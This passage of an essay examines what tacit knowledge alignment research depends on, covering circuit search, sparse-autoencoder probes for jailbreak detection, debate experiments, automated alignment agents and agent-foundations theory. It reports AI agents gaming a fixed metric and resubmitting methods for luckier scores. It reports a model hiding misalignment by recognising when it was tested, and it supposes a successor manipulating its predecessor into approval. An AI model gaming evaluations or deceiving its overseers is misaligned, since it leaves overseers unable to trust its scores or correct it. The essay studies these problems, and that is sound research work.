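5. Decide whether the explanation is correct, and persuade other researchers.

Publications cover the search and the interventions well. Free software finds circuits automatically, and a long review, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), comes with notebooks that reproduce key findings. But newcomers still have to choose settings for the search, and their choice can change the explanation they get.

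Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, measured by how much. The test case was GPT-2 small completing sentences like "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to", where the right answer is "Mary". Mahale varied seven settings of the search, including the score for judging a circuit, and took every option from published code. Of 15,840 combinations, 7,561 produced a circuit. A fixed rule then turned each circuit into a short statement about where in the model the behaviour arises and how widely it is spread. If a share p of the combinations leads to a given statement, the chance that two combinations picked at random disagree is about

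1 − Σ p²

where the sum runs over all the statements. There were nine. The most common, with a share of 41.1%, placed the behaviour in the model's early layers, and the next, with 28.5%, placed it in the late layers. Over all nine, the chance of disagreement comes to 73%. When everyone used the same score, it was still 59%. Even when the statement mentioned only the layers and the circuits were the same size, it was 27%.

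These figures come from varying the settings without any analysts taking part, and experienced analysts might avoid most of the combinations. If so, they share a standard that newcomers would need and that the published code doesn't convey. If their choices varied as widely as the settings in Mahale's grid, there would be no standard to learn. Giving the same model to ten experienced researchers and ten newcomers would help show which is true. Mahale's study also covers only one small model and one task.

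A newcomer might fall back on the usual score, faithfulness, which measures how closely a circuit on its own reproduces the whole model's behaviour. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (2026) compared pairs of circuits of the same size, found by the same search method. In its standard tests, the higher-scoring circuit did worse on new examples in 13% to 24% of pairs, depending on the method. The score is therefore a useful guide, but anyone who relies on it alone will sometimes reject the better explanation.

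### A dispute over sparse autoencoders

Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues explained in detail why the Google DeepMind team moved away from sparse autoencoders in March 2025. They tested ways to detect requests with a harmful purpose, including ones that used jailbreaks (wordings meant to get round a model's safety training). They compared the usual tool, a simple classifier called a linear probe that takes a weighted sum of the model's internal activity, with classifiers that could use only one or a few autoencoder features.

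The linear probe did better than the restricted classifiers on jailbreaks that were not in its training data, with an AUC of about 0.999. The team had expected the opposite, because the restricted classifiers had fewer chances to learn accidental patterns.

The original autoencoders had not been trained on real chat conversations, so the team trained them further on such data, which helped but not enough. The autoencoders were also useful in a way the final scores don't reflect. Their features revealed that only the harmless examples contained questions, so a probe could have scored well by looking for question marks. The team removed clues like this, which also helped the linear probe.

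Sam Marks, another interpretability researcher, replied that the experiment tested a different claim. Marks argued that even a perfect autoencoder might give no advantage on this task, so the result was evidence about the limits of interpretability in general more than about autoencoders in particular. Marks thought a fairer test would let people read the features and choose which ones the classifier may use. A member of the team answered that they had changed priorities because of many results, and that colleagues disagreed about how much weight this one deserved. In its own post, the team acknowledged growing doubt about whether even an ideal autoencoder should have won.

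Some of what divided them was relational knowledge. Marks had views about which applications were promising but had left them in "cranky google doc comments and slack messages". Another part is easy to pass on once somebody has learned it through experience. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* describes how good results for autoencoders kept disappearing when the researchers searched hard for a strong, simple baseline. A newcomer can learn "try a linear probe first" from one sentence, but it is less obvious how long to search for a strong baseline on a new problem before claiming an improvement.

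The standard of success was changing at the same time. In December 2025 the Google DeepMind team published a more general account, *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. For much of 2024 they had measured progress by how accurately an autoencoder could rebuild a model's activity from a small number of features, and they concluded that this had taught them little. They now recommend starting from a proxy task, an objective task on today's models that stands in for the real goal. Success on a good proxy would convince the researchers that they had made progress towards that goal. They note that Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic, whose work they admire, explores more freely and uses objective tasks mainly as a final check.

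Other researchers asked for different evidence. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) built artificial data whose true features they knew, and found that sparse autoencoders recovered only 9% of those features. Someone who had learned the field's standards from papers published in early 2024 might not have thought to ask for this test or a proxy task.

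### The verdict on interpretability

Deciding whether an explanation is correct is probably the weakest step. Newcomers could find a circuit and score it, yet still not know whether they had used the right score or a demanding enough comparison. The review *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) calls for ways to validate explanations without relying on researchers' intuition. Another review, *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025), reports that the field has no accepted metrics for judging explanations and that the work needs careful analysis by a human specialist. Barez and colleagues (November 2026) still describe the standards as evolving and propose a framework with five dimensions for evaluating claims.

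The knowledge at this step looks mainly collective, because it concerns what the field will accept. The strongest reason to doubt this is that there may be no such knowledge for newcomers to lack. Collective tacit knowledge requires a group whose members can recognise a correct judgement, but Marks and the Google DeepMind team drew different conclusions from the same experiment, and the researchers in *TASTE* mostly disagreed about which proposals were good.

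That seems right about what a complete explanation of a model would look like, but it is less convincing about narrower questions. Both sides in the dispute assumed that a result needs a strong baseline, and both cared about how a method performs on examples unlike its training data. They disagreed about what a failure on this particular task implied, and members of the same group can have that sort of disagreement.

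The verdict is also weaker for pragmatic work. If the aim is to build a detector, a newcomer who doesn't know what any feature means can still check whether it beats a linear probe on new jailbreaks. The difficult judgement comes earlier, when choosing a proxy task. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* suggests, for instance, that results from toy models and GPT-2 small need an especially convincing link to the real goal, because they may be quirks that don't carry over. A researcher who accepts this would also hesitate to draw large conclusions from Mahale's study.

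### Scalable oversight: a debate and its write-up

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tests whether a critic helps a weaker model judge a stronger model's answers. One model, the proposer, gives an answer and argues for it. A critic agrees or disagrees, and the judge decides whether the answer is right. In the comparison condition, called consultancy, the judge hears only from the proposer. The experiment used five pairings of debater and judge.

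The table lists the main choices that their write-up has to convey.

| Choice | What they put on record | What a newcomer might still need |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 976 programming problems and 120 visual logic puzzles, all hard and all with answers that a program can check | Which other test sets have unreliable answers (relational), and whether puzzles can stand in for work that is harder to check (collective) |
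| Judge's instructions | The full text, and a rerun with a shorter version | A reason to suspect the wording (relational) |
| Comparison | A proposer that argues for its own answer, with no critic | Whether this is the right rival for debate (collective) |
| Score | The formula, with scripts that rebuild the results | Nothing |

The score is a good example of a choice that needs no tacit knowledge. Elasky and colleagues use macro-F1. For each of the two verdicts, "right" and "wrong", they calculate

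F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

and then average the two figures. For the verdict "right", TP counts the answers that the judge correctly calls right, FP the ones it wrongly calls right, and FN the right answers it misses. Suppose that 70 of 100 answers are right and a lazy judge approves everything. Its accuracy is 70%, but its F1 is 0.82 for "right" and 0 for "wrong", so its macro-F1 is only 0.41. Anyone can follow the reasoning from the page.

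Debate raised macro-F1 by 14 to 16 points over consultancy in three pairings and made no detectable difference in the other two.

The judge's instructions included four passages meant to make it careful, such as ones telling it to work through an example itself and to treat the proposer's defence as biased. For one of the successful pairings, Elasky and colleagues read transcripts in which the judge had rejected a correct answer that both debaters supported. In these, the judge tended to invent counterexamples, often with arithmetic mistakes. They suspected that the four passages were causing this and reran the judge without them.

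Debate's score rose only from 0.833 to 0.847, while consultancy's rose from 0.692 to 0.774, so debate's lead fell from 14.0 points to 7.3. The careful wording had lowered consultancy's score much more than debate's, which accounted for about half of debate's apparent benefit in this pairing. Elasky and colleagues now treat 7.3 points as the more reliable estimate.

This resembles the long top leads that stopped early lasers from firing. The experimenters had no reason to think that this wording would penalise one condition more than the other when they wrote the instructions. The knowledge was unrecognised then, but now anyone can write the rule "try a plainer prompt in both conditions". A newcomer can check the finding because the experimenters published the prompts and saved outputs along with the code. If they had only summarised the prompts, the detail would have stayed tacit. Spotting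 the pattern in the transcripts may have taken experience, but a patient reader would have found the bad arithmetic too.

### What counts as a fair comparison

More detail helps less in judging whether the comparison was fair. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) studied 507 human judges on unfamiliar scientific topics, such as mirror life (hypothetical organisms made of mirror-image molecules). Reading a debate raised the judges' accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while consultancy made no significant difference (51.3% to 48.8%).

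In that study, each consultant had to defend an assigned answer, and every topic had a consultant for the true answer and one for the false answer. Someone who always believed the consultant would therefore be right about half the time, and the observed accuracy was close to that. Elasky and colleagues avoid this design because it can make consultancy artificially weak. But it can also be defended, since people need oversight most when a capable model is arguing for something false.

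*Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) instead keeps only the questions on which two expert models disagree from the start, so the disagreement is genuine. But this leaves out every question on which both models make the same mistake, and a judge might need the most help with those.

All three teams explain what they did and why, but none of their reasons amounts to a general rule for when a comparison is fair. A newcomer designing a fourth study would have to weigh those reasons against each other.

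The weakest step in scalable oversight is inferring from "debate helped in this experiment" that "debate is a good way to supervise AI systems". Experimenters use tasks with an answer key so that they can check the judge's answers, but the tasks they care about, such as assessing a research plan, have no answer key. Elasky and colleagues describe the claim that their result carries over to such tasks as an untested hypothesis. Deciding which experiments are close enough to the real problem seems to rely on collective knowledge.

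One could object that the field is young and is still writing down what it knows. Each complaint about fairness can be stated in a sentence, such as "don't force the consultant to lie", and becomes explicit once published. Elasky and colleagues offer a test that newcomers can run before starting. Debate should help if the critic is better than the unaided judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and if the judge checks the critic's claims for itself. In the two unsuccessful pairings, the critic was not meaningfully better than the judge at telling them apart. In one of them, the share of the judge's correct verdicts that involved checking fell from 67–82% without a critic to 16–31% with one.

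Such a test would be useful because results for one judge don't reliably hold for another. In one of Carro and colleagues' experiments with AI judges, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though the fall could be due to chance. But Elasky and colleagues point out that five pairings are too few to establish a law.

The objection holds for tasks with an answer key. A team of newcomers might design an unfair comparison, but they could discover the mistake as Elasky and colleagues did, by rerunning the judge and looking at the scores. Without an answer key, they would have only one another's opinion that the experiment was a reasonable stand-in, and they would lack the sense, passed on by experienced researchers, of which stand-ins had failed before.

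### Post-training: what an open recipe leaves out

To post-train a model, developers choose the behaviour they want, build training data, train, measure the result and decide whether the model is good enough to release. Companies keep much of this secret, so an outsider who fails to match a company's model learns little about why. Published recipes are more informative, because if an outsider fails even with an open recipe, the cause must be something other than secrecy.

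One of the most complete is *Olmo 3* (2025), the report on a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI, which publishes its training code and settings. For the base model, before any post-training, the main obstacle is cost. The larger version, with 32 billion parameters, trained at 1,960 tokens per second on each GPU (a specialised chip). Since

10¹² / 1,960 ≈ 5.1 × 10⁸ seconds

a single GPU would need about 16 years to get through a trillion tokens, and 1,000 GPUs would need about six days. Alignment researchers can avoid most of this by downloading the finished base model and repeating only the later stages.

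They would then run into more ordinary gaps. According to the report, the project's main training library supported supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns from example answers. It did not yet fully support reinforcement learning or direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers without a separate reward model. An outsider needs other software for those stages and lacks the relational knowledge of how it fits together, so they have to work that out themselves.

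Adapting a recipe to a different model involves more details of this kind. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) includes an experienced safety researcher's proposal for training Gemma 2, a small Google model. The proposal specifies a slower method for one of the model's basic calculations because the faster methods drop a cap that this family of models places on its scores, which corrupts the training. A newcomer following a recipe for another model would have no reason to look for this problem, though one sentence in the recipe would be enough to prevent it.

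Even if secrecy, cost and missing details were not obstacles, outsiders would still have to judge whether the model they had trained behaves well. A recipe can list the evaluations the original team ran, but readers can't learn from that list whether the same evaluations are right for another model, or for a kind of bad behaviour the team never saw. Judging the model's behaviour is probably the weakest step in post-training, and the knowledge it requires seems partly collective. This assessment is based on what the recipes contain, and a better test would compare outsiders who had only the recipe with members of the original team.

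### Ten failures and a fixed score

Chen and colleagues took most of this judgement out of the daily work by deciding in advance how results would be scored. They had AI agents try to reduce ten alignment failures in small open models with roughly 2 to 7 billion parameters. The failures included deception, sycophancy (giving in to a user's mistaken belief) and revealing private information. Five agents, all running on Claude Opus 4.8, worked on each failure in parallel for up to 48 hours. They read the literature, proposed a training method, tried it for about 30 minutes on one GPU, and shared the result.

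For each failure, three to five tests determined the score. On each test, Chen and colleagues calculated how much of the possible improvement a method had achieved:

closed = (score − baseline) / (1 − baseline)

The baseline is the model's score before the new training, and 1 is a perfect score. The overall score is the geometric mean of the fractions of the gap closed on each test, calculated by multiplying the fractions and taking the nth root for n tests. A method that closes 0.9, 0.9 and 0 of the gap on three tests has an ordinary average of 0.6 but a geometric mean of 0, so an agent can't succeed by ignoring the hardest test.

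The agents improved the score for all ten failures. Their top methods also did better than the untrained model on a held-out test and still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger.

For comparison, 28 researchers with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety submitted 30 ideas covering seven of the failures. Each had up to eight hours. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, and the agents took an average of 6.4 hours to do so. According to Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures*, the agents closed 85% of the gap for deception, while the researchers closed 20%.

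Chen and colleagues don't treat the comparison between researchers and agents as a direct contest, because the researchers couldn't test and revise their ideas. The agents also kept the best of about 150 attempts, and a top score chosen that way is partly luck. For deception, the best human idea and the best agent method were both based on training the model to answer under pressure as it does without pressure. The researcher had found a good approach, and the agents gained by trying many versions of it.

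However, the agents did about as well in 30 runs where they chose their own ideas as in 30 that started from a researcher's idea. Research taste apparently matters less when each attempt takes half an hour and everyone trusts the score. The same may be true of some work on scalable oversight. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* describes agents working on how to train a strong model from a weaker model's labels. On a set of chat data, they recovered 97% of the performance lost by using weak labels instead of correct ones, for about $18,000.

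### Who chose the score?

Before the agents started, Chen and colleagues judged every candidate test by reading about 25 examples and 25 model responses. They checked that the official answers were correct, that the test differed from the others, and that the responses showed the bad behaviour and not just confusion about the question. This work mattered because when the agents optimised for only one test, the improvement did not carry over to new situations.

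To choose the unseen test, Chen and colleagues also had to decide what a failure consists of. They wanted the test to involve the same mechanism as the others. In their view, lying under pressure and lying on instruction are separate mechanisms, so a fix for one need not work for the other. A researcher who saw both as deception might have chosen a different test and reported less success.

Another judgement concerned side effects. They rejected a method only if a general ability, such as arithmetic or following precise instructions, became clearly worse. With so few questions, this rule could miss a fall of up to about 11 to 13 points. Instruction-following scores fell for all ten winning methods, by 9.5 to 12 points for five of them, yet all ten passed. The rule can exclude a collapse, as they acknowledge, but somebody still has to decide whether a 12-point fall is acceptable in exchange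 for a more honest model.

Researchers also have to monitor a fixed score once the work begins. Arcadia Impact, a group that studies records of such automated research, describes two of its own runs in *Automated alignment runs are hard to study*. In one, a researcher who knew the task well missed that an agent had spent part of its time gaming the metric. In the other, the agents immediately reached the top of the scale, which nobody had intended. Chen and colleagues found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly resubmissions of the same method in the hope of a luckier score.

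A perfect score on an alignment test can be a reason to distrust the test. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed a misalignment rate of 0% on Anthropic's existing tests, but the model had also become much better at recognising when it was being tested. When interpretability researchers weakened the internal activity associated with this recognition, the rate rose to about 8%. Someone who had been handed the tests but hadn't learned to distrust them could have reported that the problem was solved.

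With a fixed metric, researchers need much less tacit judgement to search for a method, but they still need some to choose the metric and to know when to stop trusting it. Most of the knowledge needed to accept a test is now explicit, because Chen and colleagues have written down their rules for doing so. The ability to tell a deceptive response from a confused one at a glance may be partly somatic. What counts as sycophancy, and how much usefulness to give up for honesty, depends on a group's standards.

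A sceptic might answer that the judgement has mostly shrunk rather than moved. People chose the tests once, and the agents then used them to compare over a thousand methods. The tests are public, and Chen and colleagues had a model reject any write-up that left out a detail needed to repeat the training, which directly targets relational tacit knowledge. If the whole team left, newcomers could copy the setup and go on reducing the same ten failures.

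The sceptic is largely right about those ten failures, and this part of post-training seems to depend on tacit knowledge less than anything else considered here. It still depends on tacit knowledge for failures that nobody has turned into a test. Chen and colleagues list unknown and rare failures as a weakness of their approach, since agents can't improve a score without a test that produces one. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) gives a related warning that automating alignment research could persuade people that a badly misaligned system is safe, even if the agents doing the research are not trying to sabotage that research.

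A last experiment by Chen and colleagues shows how much can be achieved with a fixed score in a company setting. They asked Claude Sonnet 5 to improve an early version of the stronger Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet had most of Anthropic's alignment training. In about 60 hours, Sonnet 5 produced around 2,400 training examples, far fewer than the roughly 300,000 pairs of preferred and rejected answers used by Tülu 3, an open recipe. These examples raised the early version's score on simulated conversations to 65%, compared with 72% for the released version after the full training.

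The conversations tested only the ten failures, and Chen and colleagues caution that the result doesn't extend to alignment as a whole. Two models could score almost the same on these tests and differ in everything else that the full training was meant to change. An outsider would have to know what to test for to find those differences.

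## Which kinds theoretical alignment agendas depend on

For part of theorists' work, a computer can check a proof line by line, which is more reliable than a fixed score. Nesterov (2026), in *Can AI truly prove anything?*, recalls the mathematician David Hilbert's definition from about a hundred years ago, in which a proof is a list of formal statements. Each statement is either an axiom of logic or follows from two earlier ones, as B follows from "A" and "A implies B". Checking the proof requires only the list and the axioms.

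A theorem about alignment also needs definitions that connect its symbols to ideas such as "agent" or "safe". The definitions are in the paper, but the reasons for choosing them may not be. Someone has to judge whether the theorem is progress on the informal problem behind the definitions, and a proof checker can't help with that.

### A market in mathematical statements

One of the best-known results in agent foundations comes from *Logical Induction* (2016), by Scott Garrabrant and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in Berkeley. It concerns the probabilities a reasoner should give to mathematical statements it hasn't had time to settle. Textbook probability theory gives every provable statement a probability of 1, which suits only someone who has worked out every consequence of the axioms. A person who has never looked up the millionth digit of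 π might sensibly put the chance that it is a 7 at 10%. An AI system that has to predict what its successor will do is in a similar position if running the successor's code would take too long.

Garrabrant and colleagues imagine a market where traders buy and sell shares in statements. A share in a statement φ pays 1 if φ is true and 0 if false, and its price each day is the reasoner's probability for φ that day. A theorem prover slowly settles one statement after another. The traders are all the betting strategies that a computer can calculate reasonably fast. A trader exploits the market if its possible losses stay below some fixed amount while its possible gains grow without limit. If no trader can do this, the prices form a logical inductor.

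Suppose the prices of φ and of "not φ" both stay at 0.6. Every day, a trader sells one share of each, collects 1.20, and will owe exactly 1 whichever is true. Its profit after n days is

n × (0.6 + 0.6 − 1) = 0.2n

which grows for ever at no risk. In a logical inductor, the two prices must therefore approach a total of 1.

The main theorem is that a computer program can produce such prices. Each day the program combines the traders into a single fund with limited losses, then looks for prices at which the fund can gain almost nothing, whatever turns out to be true. These prices always exist if the traders adjust their orders gradually as prices change. Without that condition, a trader could buy φ whenever its price was below 0.5 and sell it otherwise. This trader would gain at any price below 0.5 if φ were true and at any other price if φ were false, so no price would be safe. A gradual trader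 would buy less and less as the price neared 0.5 and nothing at 0.5, so the program could choose that price.

### What a reader of the paper would miss

If everyone who worked on logical induction left, a competent mathematician could still check and repeat the proofs. "Logical Induction" also explains much of the reasoning behind its definitions, more fully than most experimental papers explain their choices. It lists properties that earlier researchers had wanted from such a theory and shows that many of them follow from a single criterion about traders. For example, a logical inductor learns to predict that certain statements are provable long before the theorem prover reaches them.

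The theorem's value is harder to learn from the paper. The guarantee covers only the long run. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that changing the prices on any finite number of days does not affect whether they form a logical inductor, so a program that priced "2 + 2 = 5" at 0.9 for its first million days could still qualify. Their algorithm is also far too slow for practical use.

An engineer might conclude that the result is irrelevant to making AI systems safe. A theorist could reply that people can't judge whether a fast method approximates good reasoning under this kind of uncertainty until they know what such reasoning would be. Both understand the theorem, so a longer proof would not help them agree.

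Some of the background to the 2016 paper is available elsewhere. In 2015 Garrabrant and others proposed a much narrower target, the Benford test. A program passes if it learns to give a probability of log₁₀ 2, about 30%, to statements that certain enormous numbers begin with a 1. A reader who knows this test can see why one criterion that covered so many properties seemed like a large advance. A newcomer who has read only the 2016 paper lacks this relational knowledge, which a reading list would supply.

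### Stating the problem

*Embedded Agency* (2018), by Abram Demski and Garrabrant, is the best-known attempt to explain what agent foundations is for. It contrasts Alexei, who plays a video game from outside it, with Emmy, who lives inside the world she has to understand. Emmy is smaller than her world, made of the same materials, and able to change herself. Demski and Garrabrant divide her difficulties into four groups: making decisions, modelling a world that contains her, handing over to successors she can't fully check, and keeping her parts from working against her.

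Someone new to the field can learn these problems from the text alone, so they are explicit. Recognising a solution is harder. Suppose a theorist defines a safe successor as one that never does anything its predecessor would have vetoed. A successor that does nothing satisfies this definition, and a computer could confirm that at once. The theorist then adds that the successor must be useful, but a successor can satisfy the new definition by manipulating its predecessor into approving everything. Each time, somebody has to recognise the case as unwanted before anyone can write a definition that excludes it.

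### Yudkowsky's claim

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, thinks this ability is very hard to pass on. His essay *AGI ruin* (2022) lists reasons to expect that advanced AI will kill everyone. In it he calls the ability to notice fatal difficulties without being argued into it "an opaque piece of cognitive machinery" that he doesn't know how to train into others. He suspects it is related to the "security mindset" of people who look for ways to break computer systems. He adds that reading the essay can't turn someone into a core alignment researcher, because that requires having been able to write it unprompted.

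This doesn't imply that theoretical work is mostly tacit. Once Yudkowsky has found a flaw, he can usually explain it at length, and that explanation is explicit knowledge. He reports trouble teaching people to find the next flaw. He also says he is claiming only that people are not on course to solve the problems on his list in time, not that the problems are impossible to solve in principle.

The evidence is one teacher's experience, and the teaching may have been at fault. Teachers of computer security can give students a practice system to attack, and the attack either works or fails. A student of alignment theory seldom gets such a clear answer, since researchers disagree about which flaws are fatal. Paul Christiano replied to Yudkowsky the same month, accepting some of the difficulties and rejecting many others. Yudkowsky might think that a student who sided with Christiano couldn't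 see the problem.

Noticing a flaw unprompted seems to be individual intellectual tacit knowledge, which Collins's relational and somatic kinds can probably cover. To test which kind it is, one could collect 200 old proposals whose flaws Yudkowsky and Christiano both accept. Newcomers would study half of them with the explanations, then look for the flaws in the other half. If they did well, the knowledge was mainly relational, because the main obstacle was that nobody had assembled the cases. If they needed months of practice and correction, the knowledge would look more somatic. The experiment would leave out the proposals on which the two men disagree, where the group's standards matter most.

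### Has nobody written enough?

Part of the obstacle is relational. In 2018 MIRI announced that it would keep most of its new results internal unless it specifically decided to release them, which makes the unreleased results concealed knowledge in Collins's sense. Theorists also abandon many definitions without publishing the reasons, so a newcomer may spend a month rediscovering why one fails. People have tried to fill these gaps. Besides Christiano's account of his own method, LessWrong lists Mark Xu's *How to do theoretical research, a personal perspective* and an interview with Caspar Oesterheld about how to do conceptual research.

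More writing of this kind would help newcomers avoid old mistakes. It would help them less in judging a new definition that avoids all those mistakes but still seems not to capture the intended concept. Theorists judge such definitions by comparing them with others the group has accepted or rejected, so this part of the knowledge seems collective. Turner would call it a set of similar habits, but either way newcomers have to acquire it by proposing ideas and being corrected, which can happen on public forums.

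### Heuristic arguments

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which Christiano founded, has a narrower theoretical programme. It studies heuristic arguments, which support a best guess about a mathematical quantity without proving that the guess is correct. ARC hopes to use them to explain a neural network's behaviour well enough to notice when the network starts producing the same behaviour for a different reason.

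One of its conjectures, which Eric Neyman set out in *A computational no-coincidence principle* (2025), tries to capture the thought that very surprising facts have explanations. Take a circuit that reversibly turns 3n bits into 3n other bits, and consider only inputs that end in n zeros. There are 2²ⁿ of them. If the circuit behaves randomly, each output has a 1 in 2ⁿ chance of also ending in n zeros, so the expected number of such outputs is

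2²ⁿ × 2⁻ⁿ = 2ⁿ

With n = 20, that is about a million, so a circuit that produces none would be an extremely unlikely coincidence unless its structure prevented them. Roughly, the conjecture is that every circuit that produces none has a fairly short explanation that a fast program can check, and that the same program accepts no explanation for 99% of random circuits.

A proof of the conjecture would be fully explicit. If somebody disproved it with a peculiar family of circuits, ARC would have to decide whether the informal idea was wrong or the formal version was badly worded. Agent foundations has the same weak step. But ARC can check some of its work against measurements. In 2024 its researchers estimated how often small language models produce rare outputs and compared the estimates with frequencies from very large samples. A newcomer can tell whether a new method does better on that test,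 so at least this part of the programme should depend less on a group's unwritten standards.

### A proof without an explanation

Mathematicians have recently had to think hard about what a proof leaves out. On 20 July 2026 Levent Alpöge announced a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, which the AI model Claude Fable had helped to find. The conjecture concerned maps that turn a list of complex numbers into another list of the same length using polynomial formulas. It said that if such a map can be undone near every point, it can be undone everywhere. The new map, in three variables, can be undone near every point but sends three different points to the same place:

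(0, 0, −1/4), (1, −3/2, 13/2) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2) all go to (−1/4, 0, 0).

A reader can check this by hand. For example, the map's last formula, 2x − 3x²y − x³z, equals 2 + 9/2 − 13/2 = 0 at the second point. By the next day, Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz had verified the map with the proof assistant Isabelle (*Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*, 2026).

The full result was on record almost immediately, but nobody could see from the formulas why it worked. The mathematician Terence Tao wrote in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026), on his blog What's new, that it looked like a "massive miracle", because over a thousand coefficients had to cancel. He then rebuilt the map from a simpler operation, multiplying a linear polynomial by a quadratic one to get a cubic. A typical cubic has three linear factors, and any of them could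 have been the linear polynomial, so three different starting pairs give the same product and the map can't be undone overall. But near any one pair, a small change in the cubic moves its roots only slightly, so it remains clear which root came from the linear polynomial. Tao had no completely satisfactory explanation for one remaining step, which he checked by calculation.

The missing explanation was probably not tacit knowledge at first, since there is no sign that anyone had it. Tao and others worked out most of it from the public record within days, though few readers have their training.

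### Tao's observation

Tao expects many results to go without such treatment. In a talk transcribed as *New Mathematical Workflows in the Age of AI*, he predicts that AI will produce solutions to problems people care about, but that "nobody can give a talk on" them. The field would not progress because people couldn't use the proofs. In a post about what he calls an era of proof abundance, Tao separates generating a proof, verifying it and digesting it, and says that these no longer happen at the same pace. A website that tracks the problems of the mathematician Paul Erdős had nearly twenty claimed solutions awaiting assessment, compared with one or two before.

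According to Chuma and colleagues, Tao has also said this is already happening. In his account, people who prompt an AI system to solve a problem often can't answer questions about the solution, and that solution leads to fewer seminars and collaborations than a human one would. In a September 2026 post, Tao (2026) listed lessons, insights, collaborations and new targets as things lost by going straight for the solution.

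Bad writing is part of the trouble. OpenAI released more than 700 research papers on 6 October 2026, and Calegari (2026), in *Mathematics has changed. Let's act like it*, found tremendous ideas in them but called the writing atrocious. Better exposition would fix that, and Sanderson (2026), in *If math is more than proof*, proposes giving it the academic credit that new proofs have received. But someone has to understand a proof before they can explain it, which dynomight (2026) suggests limits the pace in *Scattered thoughts on how doing math feels these days*. AI often does in minutes what would have taken dynomight hours, but it raises their output by only about 50% because it is still bad at some other steps.

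### If alignment proofs become cheap

Agent foundations should benefit at first if AI systems make proofs easy to produce. A theorist with a new definition of a safe successor could ask an AI system to look for strange cases that satisfy it, and might learn overnight that a successor that never acts would qualify. The somatic skill of sensing early that a proof will fail would become less valuable, since trying the proof would take little effort. The theorist would still have to say which of the strange cases are unacceptable.

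A developer who wants to rely on a theorem about safe successors has to understand its statement and know whether its assumptions hold for the system in question, but may not need to understand the proof, which a computer can check. Cohn (2026), in *The technical debt of AI-generated mathematics*, doubts that people can separate answers from understanding in this way, because without understanding they can't work out what they need to know. Logical induction supports Cohn's view. Its statement includes the condition that traders adjust gradually, which a developer might drop as a technicality. Someone who has followed the proof knows that the prices may not exist without it. The logical induction paper explains this condition, but an unexplained AI proof might contain several like it.

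Campante (2026), in *AI being great at math makes human mathematicians more valuable, not less*, argues that experts who can work out what an AI system has done may become more valuable, even as progress in AI erodes some of their expertise. But newcomers become experts partly by attempting problems themselves, as the physicists in Reyes Galindo's study did, so a field that leaves all its proofs to machines would need another way to train newcomers.

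As proofs become easier to produce, relational knowledge could also become scarcer. Tao (2026) wrote on 8 September that identifying a promising problem is now "the scarce and precious resource". Even a rumour that someone is working on a problem can set off a large AI effort to solve it first, so mathematicians have a reason to keep good problems to themselves. An alignment theorist who mainly wants the problem solved has less reason to hide it, but one who needs a publication to get a job may still hide it.

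### Where theory is the most recorded kind of research

Theory should arguably depend on tacit knowledge less than any other kind of research, because theorists work with definitions, theorems and arguments, all of which are texts. No laboratory habit can spoil a proof the way an overly long electrical lead stopped early lasers from working, and a company can't hide the crucial part of a theorem by withholding a model's weights.

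That is true of repeating published results, and increasingly true of extending them when the definitions stay fixed. Newcomers with the papers and a good AI system could probably prove new theorems about logical inductors without meeting Garrabrant. For these two tasks, agent foundations depends less on its people than interpretability or post-training does.

Theoretical alignment research may depend more on these kinds of tacit knowledge when judging new work. Even in pure mathematics, people sometimes have to decide what a problem was asking. When an AI system solved problem 728 on the Erdős website, Tao wrote that it had done so in the spirit of the problem, "as reconstructed by" the website's community. That community could work from a short text and a shared idea of what Erdős usually wanted. Agent foundations researchers start from a much vaguer question, how to make a powerful agent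 trustworthy, and they can rarely learn from experiments that they have formalised it badly. An interpretability researcher who has lost touch with the field's standards can at least find out that a detector doesn't work.

Agent foundations therefore depends mainly on collective knowledge, which theorists use to judge whether a proved theorem is progress on alignment. It also depends on a good deal of relational knowledge about definitions that failed. This conclusion would be wrong if newcomers with only the published record, including the public arguments, sorted new definitions into promising and hopeless much as experienced theorists do. It would also be wrong if experienced theorists, judging separately, disagreed with one another as often as newcomers did, because they would then have no shared standard to depend on.
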